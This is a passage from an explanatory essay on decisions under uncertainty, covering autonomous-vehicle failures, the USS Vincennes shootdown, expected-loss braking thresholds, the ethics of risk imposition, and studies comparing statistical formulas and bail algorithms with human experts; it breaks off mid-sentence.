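A second Waymo recall, in June 2026, involved motorway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in April, five of them on one day, and that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on May 18. Waymo attributes the incidents to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Only the first is a misclassification. Waymo restricted motorway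 driving until it had updated the software, which now slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone rather than only when it has confirmed one.

### USS Vincennes, July 1988

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport with both civilian and military traffic. The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, detected the plane almost immediately. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The official American inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's recollections with the data that Aegis had recorded.

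The crew first misidentified the aircraft. Aeroplanes carry transponders, which reply to radar signals with a code, and the airliner was transmitting a civilian one. But an operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. According to the inquiry, he had left his equipment set to the area around the airport, so he probably picked up a military aircraft there while the airliner was flying away. The crew also knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, so a fighter seemed likely even before they saw any radar data. A crew member checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

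Crew members then called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. According to the recorded data, it climbed steadily and was above 12,000 feet when the ship launched its missiles. Fogarty's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect.

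The American military was investigating its own crew and expensive weapon system, so it had reasons to be lenient on both. The finding about the climb is still hard to doubt, because it is based on recordings and contradicts the crew's account. The verdict that the equipment worked as designed is less reassuring, because the design made the mistake easier. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so operators read it as a number on a small display and had to compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The inquiry itself recommended looking at ways to put this information on the large screens.

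A later explanation concerns Aegis's track numbers. The airliner was first track 4474 and then became 4131, the number the frigate Sides had given it. Aegis reused 4474 for a distant military aircraft that was descending. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received correct data about the military aircraft instead of the airliner. If this happened, it resembles the failure in Tempe, where the system stopped using an object's past positions after giving it a new label.

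Several people could have prevented the attack. An officer on the Vincennes warned that the aircraft might be a commercial one, and the captain acknowledged the warning. The captain of the Sides, whose crew was tracking the same aircraft, had judged that it was no threat. The Vincennes also sent repeated radio warnings, but most were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, so its silence was poor evidence of hostility. The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat, while he was also directing a gun battle.

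### Where the errors entered and who could have caught them

In Tempe, the software misclassified what it had detected, which made its forecast wrong too. In Waymo's first school bus violations, the cars correctly stopped but then wrongly predicted what the bus was about to do. Better sensors would have done little to prevent the other two errors. On January 12, a person supplied a false observation. On the Vincennes, the radar measured the altitude correctly, and the error arose as the information passed from the display to the captain.

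In each case, correct information was available in the system or close to it. The Uber software had recorded enough positions to show a woman crossing the road, but it discarded them. The Waymo car's cameras had a view of the stop arms as it drove past, and the Aegis consoles displayed a rising altitude. Each case lacked a check that used this information independently and could act on it. Volvo's emergency braking, which had its own radar and camera, would have been such a check, but it was switched off. The captain of the Sides had his own evidence but did not intervene, and the Uber operator could have braked but wasn't looking.

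A second check, whether human or machine, therefore helps only under certain conditions. The remote assistant in Michigan was a second check, but the car would have done better without the assistant if it had waited for the stop arms to fold.

These cases show how errors can happen, but not how often. Investigators examined them because something had gone wrong, while encounters that cars handle correctly don't get reports. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even with an exact mileage, we could infer very little about the underlying rate from one death. By the usual 95% standard, a single event is compatible with a true average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 events over the same distance, a range of about two hundredfold.

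The same difficulty affects claims about school buses. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calls Waymo's performance at stopping for them "shockingly bad compared to human drivers". Data from Austin could help test this, because the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, and they record violations by both human drivers and driverless cars. Calculating a violation rate also requires the number of stopped buses each group encountered, including those it lawfully waited for. The five human drivers and one Waymo car that passed the bus on January 12 are not enough to estimate either group's rate.

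## How uncertainty should shape the choice of action

A car whose software estimates a 3% chance that a shape at the kerb is a pedestrian still has to either brake or carry on. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the lowest *expected loss*, which is the average of the action's losses across all possible states, weighted by the probability of each state.

Suppose that braking for nothing has a loss of $B$, failing to brake for a pedestrian has a loss of $F$, and the right choice has no loss. If the probability of a pedestrian is $p$, braking has an expected loss of $(1-p)B$ and carrying on has an expected loss of $pF$. Braking is better when $pF > (1-p)B$, which rearranges to

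$$p > \frac{B}{B+F}$$

If braking when there is no pedestrian has a loss of 1, and carrying on when there is one has a loss of 99, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above 1%. At 3%, carrying on has an expected loss of 2.97, and braking has an expected loss of 0.97.

Software that acts on the most likely label in effect uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad. When the earlier obstacle detector raises an alarm, the chance of an obstacle is 9%. "Empty" is still the most likely label, so a car that followed the label would never brake. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a missed obstacle as a loss of 99, this car would lose 9,900 over 100,000 frames by missing all 100 obstacles. A car that braked at every alarm would lose 1,098, from 999 needless stops and one missed obstacle.

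When the threshold for action is low, small probabilities need to be well calibrated. If a classifier assigns a probability of 0.5% to cases where the true frequency is 2%, the car carries on when it should brake. That gap of 1.5 percentage points would hardly show in an average calibration error, but it roughly doubles the expected loss, from 0.98 to 1.98.

### Carrying a doubtful label into the plan

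Doubt about a label matters to a car mainly because different objects move differently. Suppose a classifier gives an object a 60% chance of being a bicycle, 30% a pedestrian and 10% a static object. In that position, bicycles enter the car's path 0.5% of the time, pedestrians 50% and static objects never. The chance that this object will enter the path is

$$0.6 \times 0.005 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0 = 15.3\%$$

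If the classifier passes on only the label "bicycle", the forecast is 0.5%, which is below the braking threshold, so the planner would not brake even with a perfect model of how bicycles move.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two forecasting programs with nearly the same design. HAICU receives an object's past positions and the probability that the object belongs to each class, while Trajectron++ receives no class probabilities. The team connected each program to the same planner. The planner keeps the car outside a region that should contain the other vehicle with a chosen probability, so it leaves more room when the forecast is more spread out.

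They trained both programs on a dataset that retains the class probabilities, and HAICU's forecasts there were more accurate. Then they ran *closed-loop* simulations, in which the car's actions affect what it encounters next and the other vehicles react to it. These are the overall scores, which combine safety, comfort and progress:

| Forecaster | Looking 3 seconds ahead | Looking 8 seconds ahead |
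|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Every vehicle keeps its present velocity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The difference between HAICU and Trajectron++ is small compared with its statistical uncertainty for 3-second forecasts, but not for 8-second forecasts. With 8-second forecasts, HAICU also kept the car an average of 2.5 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.2 seconds for Trajectron++.

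However, the closed-loop benchmark, nuPlan, supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU drove without the information that was supposed to give it an advantage. The result suggests that training with class probabilities produced more useful forecasts, but it doesn't show that passing on uncertainty about a particular object's class made the car safer around that object. HAICU's predicted positions were less accurate than Trajectron++'s on nuPlan, although its probability distributions had better logarithmic scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the distribution matters more to this kind of planner than the accuracy of the best guess. This is plausible because the planner uses the spread of the forecast to decide where the car may go, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the crude constant-velocity forecast also beat Trajectron++ at both ranges with a much worse logarithmic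 score.

The team also tried decreasing and increasing the variance of HAICU's forecasts before passing them to the planner. Dividing the variance by three raised the overall score from 0.73 to 0.77, and the car made more progress, but the average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds. An overall score can therefore improve even when safety margins get smaller.

### Belief states

A car rarely has to decide from one observation. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is the standard model of repeated decisions by a system that cannot observe the state directly. It specifies how each action changes the state, how likely each observation is in each state, and the reward for each action. The system keeps a *belief state*, which is a probability for every possible state given everything it has observed and done so far. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$,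 the belief $b$ becomes

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)$$

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief, and Bayes' rule then updates that prediction with the observation.

Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, use the example of a car at a junction that watches a traffic light with a camera. Updating the car's belief about the light exactly requires the probability of each possible image of a green light, and nobody can list all of those images. They use the output of an image classifier instead, and prove that this gives the exact belief if the classifier's probabilities are exact. The proof assumes that every colour is equally likely before the image arrives. If the classifier was trained mostly on green lights, its probabilities would already reflect how common they are, and the update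 would count that frequency twice.

Say the car's old belief and its knowledge of the light's timing give a 19% chance of green, and the classifier gives the new image 80%. The combined belief is

$$\frac{0.19 \times 0.8}{0.19 \times 0.8 + 0.81 \times 0.2} \approx 48\%$$

so the car should not yet act as if the light is green.

The classifier may be unreliable, for instance when snow covers the light, so Schäfers and colleagues give each image an uncertainty score $u$ from 0 to 1, usually by Monte Carlo dropout. They test two ways of using this score. The first ignores the image if $u$ is above a threshold, which leaves the belief at 19%. The second mixes the classifier's probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes, weighted by $u$, and ignores the image once $u$ reaches 0.5. With $u = 0.4$, the classifier's 80% for green becomes $0.4 \times 50\% + 0.6 \times 80\% = 68\%$, and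 the belief rises only to 33%.

On clear images at the simulated junction, this caution slightly lowered the average reward, from −3.57 without discounting to −4.11 with the weighted method and −4.47 with the threshold. A system told the true colour scored −3.32, and one that did not use the camera scored −15.4. When the team added noise to most of the images, stricter thresholds improved results at the junction but worsened them in a task where a robot located itself by recognising flowers. This was probably because the classifier had narrowed the many species to a few, so even an uncertain answer ruled out most locations.

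Noise still degraded every version of the method more at the junction than in the other tasks. The classifier often misread noisy traffic lights with high confidence, so its uncertainty score gave no reason to discount those readings. A belief state can correct such an error only if earlier observations, another sensor or knowledge of how lights change contradicts it strongly enough.

### Guarding against bad outcomes

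Expected loss is *risk-neutral*, so a 1% chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. An engineer might prefer a guarantee that the loss will rarely exceed some level. An action's *value-at-risk* is the smallest level that its loss has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of exceeding, where $\alpha$ is a chosen risk. The *risk-averse* rule is to choose the action with the lowest value-at-risk.

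Simeone proves that a system can follow this rule using only a prediction set, without the full posterior. The system takes any set that contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and chooses the action whose worst loss within the set is smallest. (With utilities instead of losses, this is the *max-min* rule.) The loss cannot exceed that worst case when the true state is in the set, so the bound holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

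The best possible guarantee depends on choosing the right set of states. For any action, consider the set of states in which its loss is no higher than its value-at-risk. By definition, this set contains the true state with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, and the worst loss in it is no higher than the value-at-risk. Searching for the lowest worst-case loss over all actions and all sets with at least this probability therefore finds the action with the lowest value-at-risk.

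This rule can ignore rare disasters. With a 3% chance of a pedestrian and $\alpha$ at 5%, carrying on has no loss 97% of the time, so its value-at-risk is 0, while braking's is 1. A car following this supposedly risk-averse rule therefore carries on, although the expected loss is three times as high as for braking. It would do the same if hitting a pedestrian had a loss of a million. The set that gives the best guarantee is {no pedestrian}, because leaving out the most dangerous state lowers the loss that can be guaranteed.

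In this two-state example, the rule is to brake when the chance of a pedestrian exceeds $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ at 1% therefore has the same effect as choosing losses of 1 and 99. Engineers only have to rank the losses, not put numbers on them, but they then have to reflect the stakes in $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is zero, the set has to include every possible state. A car that planned for the worst case might then never pass a parked van, because someone could always step out from behind it.

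If the sets come from conformal prediction, the guarantee about losses holds only on average over all observations, as the sets' own guarantee does.

### Slowing down, looking again and abstaining

Most real choices include intermediate options, such as slowing a little instead of braking hard or carrying on. Suppose slowing a little has a loss of 20 if there is a pedestrian, since the car may still hit her, and 0.1 if there isn't. With the other losses unchanged, the car should carry on if the probability of a pedestrian is below about 0.13%, slow down if it is between 0.13% and 4.3%, and brake hard if it is higher. At 3%, slowing has an expected loss of 0.70, compared with 0.97 for braking hard.

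Slowing also gives the car time to look again. We can calculate the most that another look could be worth. If the only actions are braking and carrying on, the expected loss of the better one is the smaller of $1-p$ and $99p$. Perfect information would reduce it to zero, so that is its value:

| Chance of a pedestrian | Best action now | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Carry on | 0.10 |
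| 1% | Either | 0.99 |
| 10% | Brake | 0.90 |
| 50% | Brake | 0.50 |

Information is worth most at the braking threshold of 1%, where a small change in the probability would change the decision. Entropy is highest at 50%, but the car should already brake at that probability. A system that looks again whenever entropy is high would therefore spend much of its effort on cases where the decision is already clear.

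*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes resolving only the uncertainties that would change the plan. In its system, SIGMA, a car drives with its own fast software and can query a slower vision-language model on a remote server. The car generates several scenes consistent with what its sensors have detected, makes a plan for each, and calculates how much better these plans are, on average, than the plan for a cautious reading of the scene. It sends a query only if this improvement outweighs the penalties for the query and the delay, and if the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. The car's own planner stays in control and checks any route the server returns.

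On a simulated 110-metre route with four unfamiliar objects, SIGMA made two queries and finished in 22.35 seconds on average. A car that queried every 5 seconds made four and took 24.09 seconds. Changing that interval to 5.5 seconds cut the time to 23.53 seconds, so some of the difference was luck in the timing. The largest gain came at a crossroads, where SIGMA queried while following a slow truck, overtook it, and finished in 17.28 seconds instead of 23.40. In slower tests with no unfamiliar objects or only one, SIGMA was slightly slower than the car that queried at fixed intervals.

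The calculation assumes that any mistakes in the car's reading of the scene make it too cautious. If a reply would reveal a hazard that the car had missed, the corrected scene would be harder to drive through, so the calculated benefit of the reply would be negative even though it might prevent a crash. The car also uses low confidence to flag unfamiliar objects, but this caught only 61% of them in a test with new kinds of object. The method seems better suited to avoiding needless caution than to finding unnoticed dangers.

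A system that can defer, or abstain, must assign a loss to that choice too. Simeone describes setting it either as a fixed penalty or as the loss from whatever the other decision-maker does. A fixed penalty is the same whether that decision-maker is careful or careless. When the Waymo car in Austin sent a query about whether a school bus's signals were active, the loss that mattered came from acting on the wrong answer.

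Simeone's action set can also include "safe" actions, whose results are acceptable in any state consistent with the observation. A diagnostic program often has one, such as ordering another scan, though even that may delay treatment. A moving car may have no safe action, because at 45 mph it travels 40 metres during a two-second wait for an answer, and stopping in a motorway lane creates a new hazard.

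### Does factual uncertainty need its own moral evaluation?

This section has so far taken the losses as given. Much of the philosophical literature on driverless cars has tried to work out what those losses should be by adapting the *trolley problem*, a set of thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the car version, a crash is unavoidable and the software has to choose the victims.

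Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that comparing these algorithms to trolley cases is misleading. Someone at the trolley switch decides alone and on the spot, whereas groups of people decide in advance how a car will respond to many kinds of situation. Trolley cases also set aside legal and moral responsibility, and their outcomes are certain. Suppose a truck swerves towards a car with five passengers, and the car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where an old man is walking. The car has no certain information about how heavy the truck is, whether its driver will brake in time, how slippery the road is or whether the man will jump aside. Many people would object to mounting the pavement if it were certain to kill him, but Nyholm and Smids suggest that many might accept a 1% chance of killing him. Trolley cases give no guidance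 on how high the chance must be before the manoeuvre becomes wrong.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019), Keeling replies that trolley cases have a narrower purpose, which is to establish what should count as a loss. Most people think a driver may divert a trolley from five people to one, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to give five others his organs. Both cases involve the same number of deaths, so something besides the amount of harm must matter, perhaps the difference between killing and letting die. The losses assigned to a car's possible actions can reflect that difference, and expected utility calculations then account for the probabilities. Physicists similarly use the ideal gas law to learn about real gases, although no ideal gas exists.

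Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, argues that moral questions remain after the losses are settled. For example, how fast a car may go depends on how reliably it can identify and avoid what is ahead. Lundgren argues that how reliable it must be is itself a moral question, and that the answer varies by situation.

A defender of Keeling's position could answer that expected loss already settles this. The 1% braking threshold followed from the losses alone, without a separate judgement about how much uncertainty is acceptable, and one could derive a speed the same way. But this argument works only if minimising expected loss is the right way to treat other people. If people have a right not to be exposed to certain risks, or if the distribution of risk matters, the formula omits a moral consideration that no trolley case could have revealed.

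Lundgren raises a stronger objection about missing information. Suppose three facts about a situation are morally relevant, but the car's sensors can detect only two. Even with perfect moral principles, the software will treat situations that differ only in the third fact as the same. Expected loss averages only over the states that someone has listed, so it cannot account for any others. In Tempe, the software gave no probability to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so no weighting of the losses would have helped.

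More sensors would reduce uncertainty, but Lundgren argues that they also create moral problems. If it mattered whether a pedestrian was a grandmother, a car could use facial recognition and a database to identify her, but this would make every car part of a mass surveillance system. Extra inputs can also make a system harder to understand, or too slow to decide in time. Designers therefore have to consider together how much uncertainty is acceptable and what data the car may collect to reduce it.

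The dilemma may be less important than writers on the trolley problem assume. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) argues that, with the limited information a car would have, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving because of how tyres grip the road. If so, the more important moral choice is usually how fast to drive beforehand.

### Who may set the losses?

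Companies now make many of these choices when they tune their software. They may not write down the losses they assign to each error, but we can infer the ratio between them from the threshold for acting. A car that brakes only when the probability that braking is needed exceeds $t$ behaves as if failing to brake were $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as braking for nothing. A 1% threshold implies a ratio of 99 to 1. A 10% threshold implies only 9 to 1, which few people would defend if the likely result of not braking were a death. When Uber suppressed its car's braking for a second in Tempe, it in effect gave a large weight to avoiding false alarms, and no one outside the company had agreed to that.

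Letting each owner choose would not solve the problem. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, discusses whether everyone should have the same "ethics settings". The case for common settings is strong when one person chooses the settings and another bears the risk. If an owner who hates sudden stops raises the loss for needless braking from 1 to 5, the threshold rises from 1% to 4.8%, which gives the owner a smoother ride but puts pedestrians at greater risk.

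Some critics of trolley cases conclude that the values are a political matter and should reflect a compromise among everyone affected. They seem right about who has the authority to decide. But people negotiating a compromise still need reasons to prefer one set of losses to another, and they can get some from moral arguments, including those based on imagined cases. Public decisions would also have to cover ordinary driving as well as rare crashes, since choices about speed and following distance distribute risk on every trip. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, treats how risk is distributed between the users of these vehicles and other people as also a question of business ethics.

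### Imposing risk on other people

The best argument for minimizing expected loss is that a fleet makes the same kind of decision millions of times. Over that many decisions, the average loss will be close to the expected loss, so a rule with a higher expected loss will almost certainly do more total harm, as measured by the loss function. If everyone is equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian, everyone has reason to prefer the rule that does the least total harm.

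But people are not equally likely to be in each position, and adding up losses allows small benefits to many people to outweigh a grave risk to one. Suppose a driverless bus carries 100 passengers and a needless stop has a loss of 1 for each. If hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 99, the braking threshold rises to about 50%. That loss is arguably far too low for a likely death, and a loss of a million would bring the threshold down to 0.01%. But enough jolted passengers could still outweigh any finite loss, and an infinite loss would rule out driving whenever there was any chance of hitting someone.

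Expected loss also ignores who bears the risk. For example, one manoeuvre might give each of 100 passengers a one-in-a-million chance of death, while another gives a single cyclist a one-in-10,000 chance. The expected number of deaths is the same, but the passengers, unlike the cyclist, chose the trip and benefit from it. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include how a harm came about, so a defender of expected loss could add a loss for unfairness. But if any moral judgement can be counted as a loss, the formula no longer helps anyone decide which judgements to make.

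A right against being put at risk would protect the cyclist more directly. It could also explain why exposing someone to danger can be wrong even when nothing happens, a question that Nyholm and Smids say never comes up in trolley cases. An absolute right would rule out all driving, since every trip puts somebody at some risk. Defenders of a right against risk therefore need to say which risks are permissible, perhaps those that are small, unavoidable and part of a practice that benefits the people exposed to them.

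A reasonable compromise is to minimise expected loss only among actions that keep the risk to each person below a limit. The intersection system built by Xu and colleagues, for example, limited the chance of collision to 1%. Software would still need a rule for emergencies in which every action exceeds the limit, and minimising the harm seems the obvious choice. A limit on the risk from each encounter also doesn't limit a person's total risk. If the limit were one in 10,000, a pedestrian who met 1,000 cars, each posing the maximum allowed risk, would have almost a 10% chance of being hit.

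## How a machine is compared with human experts

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before anyone built a driverless car. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of forecasting from facts about a person. In *clinical prediction*, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In *statistical prediction*, a fixed formula combines the facts, perhaps by adding up points for test scores and past behaviour, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer.

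Meehl found about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, on questions such as which parolees would reoffend. Grove and Meehl recall in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every study.

Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). They put the results on a common scale and counted a difference as substantial if it was roughly as large as the gap between getting 50% and 60% of cases right. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. How much experience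 the experts had made little difference, and they did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. In roughly half the studies, neither method was substantially better. The formula may be the better choice in a tie because it costs less, but a tie doesn't show that the experts predicted badly.

### Why crude formulas beat the people they imitate

Most of these formulas are *linear models*, which multiply each fact by a weight and add up the results. Regression finds the weights that best fit past cases, so its advantage over a person is not very surprising. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reported the more surprising result that models with badly chosen weights also beat people.

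One way to get such weights is to fit a model to a judge's own forecasts and then use the model in place of the judge. The model never sees a real outcome, so it can only have learned about the subject from the judge. These are the average correlations between forecasts and outcomes in four of the studies Dawes summarizes, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless:

| Forecast | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
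|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

A model of a judge can predict better than the judge partly because it is consistent. A judge who is tired, or who has just read a brilliant application, may mark the same file differently from one day to the next, while the model gives it the same mark every time. But models with random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better. Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study and fixed only their direction, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour. The judges' weights therefore reflected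 little expertise beyond knowing whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction.

Exact weights matter little because sums with different weights tend to rise and fall together. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and equally variable, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80. Equal weights beat regression on new cases in three of the four studies, because regression also fits chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes says regression needs 15 to 20 cases for each fact in the formula.

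Experts are still needed to decide which facts to look at. In one study that Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. A neural network that learns from raw pixels also does much of the choosing, which Dawes's formulas left to experts.

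### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of what a formula can miss. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would lower the estimate. The formula could hardly have included this fact, because too few people in any dataset have broken a leg that day to estimate its weight.

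Experts should clearly override the formula in such a case, but their other reasons for overriding may not be as good as a broken leg. Suppose a formula gets 80% of yes-or-no cases right. An override reverses its answer, so an expert who overrides 100 cases improves on the formula only if it was wrong in more than 50 of them. The formula is wrong in 20 of 100 typical cases, so the expert has to find its mistakes more than two and a half times as often as random picking would.

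Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to override actuarial predictions see too many exceptions, and that their overrides are wrong more often than right. More recently, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could ignore it, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, reports that the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The judges had information that the algorithm did not use, including details of the charges and the defendant's mental health. Even so, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose no better than at random.

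The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so some judges do seem to recognise decisive facts in bail cases that the algorithm misses. The philosophers Bishop and Trout recommend that experts sometimes hand their cases to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve". This evidence suggests that doing so would improve the decisions of most judges and worsen those of a few, and a court would need good records of past overrides to know which judges are which.

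### What a fair comparison needs

The result of a comparison can depend heavily on how researchers set it up. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts a study in which Dressel and Farid asked 400 people recruited online to each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. *Psychological AI* cites this result as evidence against COMPAS, which uses more than 130 undisclosed variables.

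Dressel and Farid told participants after each answer whether it was correct, feedback that judges don't get. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment under the same conditions and got nearly the same result. On three other sets of cases, algorithms did better than people, especially when participants got no feedback. Algorithms also did better than people when the descriptions contained more facts, as a real file would.

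Giving the machine and the expert the same information and time isolates skill at using the evidence. It can also handicap the expert, for example if a doctor has to read a scan without the patient's history. A hospital choosing between them may care more about how each performs with the information and time it would normally have. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things, and a machine that wins one may lose the other.

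The ground truth used to score the machine and the experts also needs care. Courts record arrests rather than crimes, so a program that predicts "reoffending" partly predicts where the police patrol. In medicine, the correct answer is often defined as the majority opinion of a panel of doctors. A program trained on similar opinions is then counted as correct when it repeats the panel's mistakes, while a doctor who rightly disagrees with the panel is counted as wrong. A biopsy or several years of follow-up is a better standard when available.

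Test cases should resemble those the machine would meet in use. If half the scans in a test show cancer, readers may look harder than they would in screening, where nearly all scans are normal. Leaving out blurred or ambiguous scans makes the test easier for both the readers and the machine, but it probably helps the machine more if it was trained on clean scans.

A claim that a machine is "better than a human" needs to specify the human benchmark, which could be the average person doing the job, an attentive one, or the best. Suppose US drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and drunk drivers cover 2% of the miles and cause a third of the deaths (the last two figures are invented). The rate for sober drivers is then 0.74, so a driverless car with a rate of 0.90 is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober one. If the benchmark is the best human, the highest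 scorer among 29 clinicians, for example, was probably also lucky and should be tested on new cases before that score is used as the standard.

### When past decisions hide the outcomes

A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases him. Data like these have *selective labels*, meaning that earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. The graduate students in Dawes's table are another example. The admissions committee's forecasts correlated only 0.19 with later ratings, but the comparison covered only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, so the correlation doesn't reflect any success the committee had in rejecting weak ones.

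Selective labels can also mislead an algorithm. For example, judges might release defendants with a certain record only if their families come to court, and nearly all of those released might return. An algorithm trained on defendants' records, but not on whether their families came, will associate that record with low risk. It will then recommend releasing defendants with that record even when their families stayed away.

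Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to get round this problem with 758,027 bail cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released later failed to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear from the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants in the algorithm's riskiest 1%, and more than half of those failed to appear.

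In a simulation, the algorithm detained as many people as the judges had, starting with those it rated riskiest, and failures to appear fell by up to 24.7%. Or it could detain up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Both figures assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, which is uncertain because of selective labels.

The researchers therefore made a second comparison that needed far less guesswork. Courts had assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. In an example with invented numbers, a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 104 fail to appear. The algorithm then picks the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and detains them. Their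 outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released all 900. If 45 of those 100 failed to appear, the algorithm's 800 releases include 90 failures, compared with the strict judge's 104.

In the real data, the algorithm reduced failures as much as the stricter judges did while detaining only 48.2% as many extra people. A model that predicted the judges' own decisions also did better than the judges, which is Dawes's effect.

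UChicago Crime Lab (2024) identifies two difficulties in comparing an algorithm with judges. Researchers don't know the judges' preferences, so a judge who releases a risky young defendant may be showing leniency rather than misjudging the risk. Judges may also know things that are missing from the data. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed the first difficulty by showing that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they checked, including violent crime, and also reduce racial disparities. The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested whether New York judges' decisions matched those of someone with consistent aims. At least 32% of the judges failed this test, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, though Rambachan stresses that more accurate predictions would not necessarily lead to better decisions.

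A more damaging objection is that the study left out whether judges set bail and how much, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of it, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, notes. Many defendants stay in jail because they cannot pay an amount that the judge meant to be affordable. The study counts these cases as decisions to detain, so some of the judges' apparent errors arose because defendants could not pay. The simulation also treats the algorithm's decisions as final, and letting judges override them might erase much of the gain. The 24.7% is therefore best read as an upper limit.

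### How much driving a rare harm requires

For fatal crashes, the outcomes are visible but there are very few of them. Suppose a fleet has a true rate of $\lambda$ deaths per mile and deaths occur independently. The probability of no deaths in $n$ miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

The chance of a clean record of length $n$ falls to 5% when $\lambda n = \ln 20$, or about 3, where $\lambda$ is the true rate. If the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean record this long would have less than a 5% chance of occurring, so $3/n$ is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

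*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the human benchmark as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To get the upper bound down to that rate, a fleet has to drive

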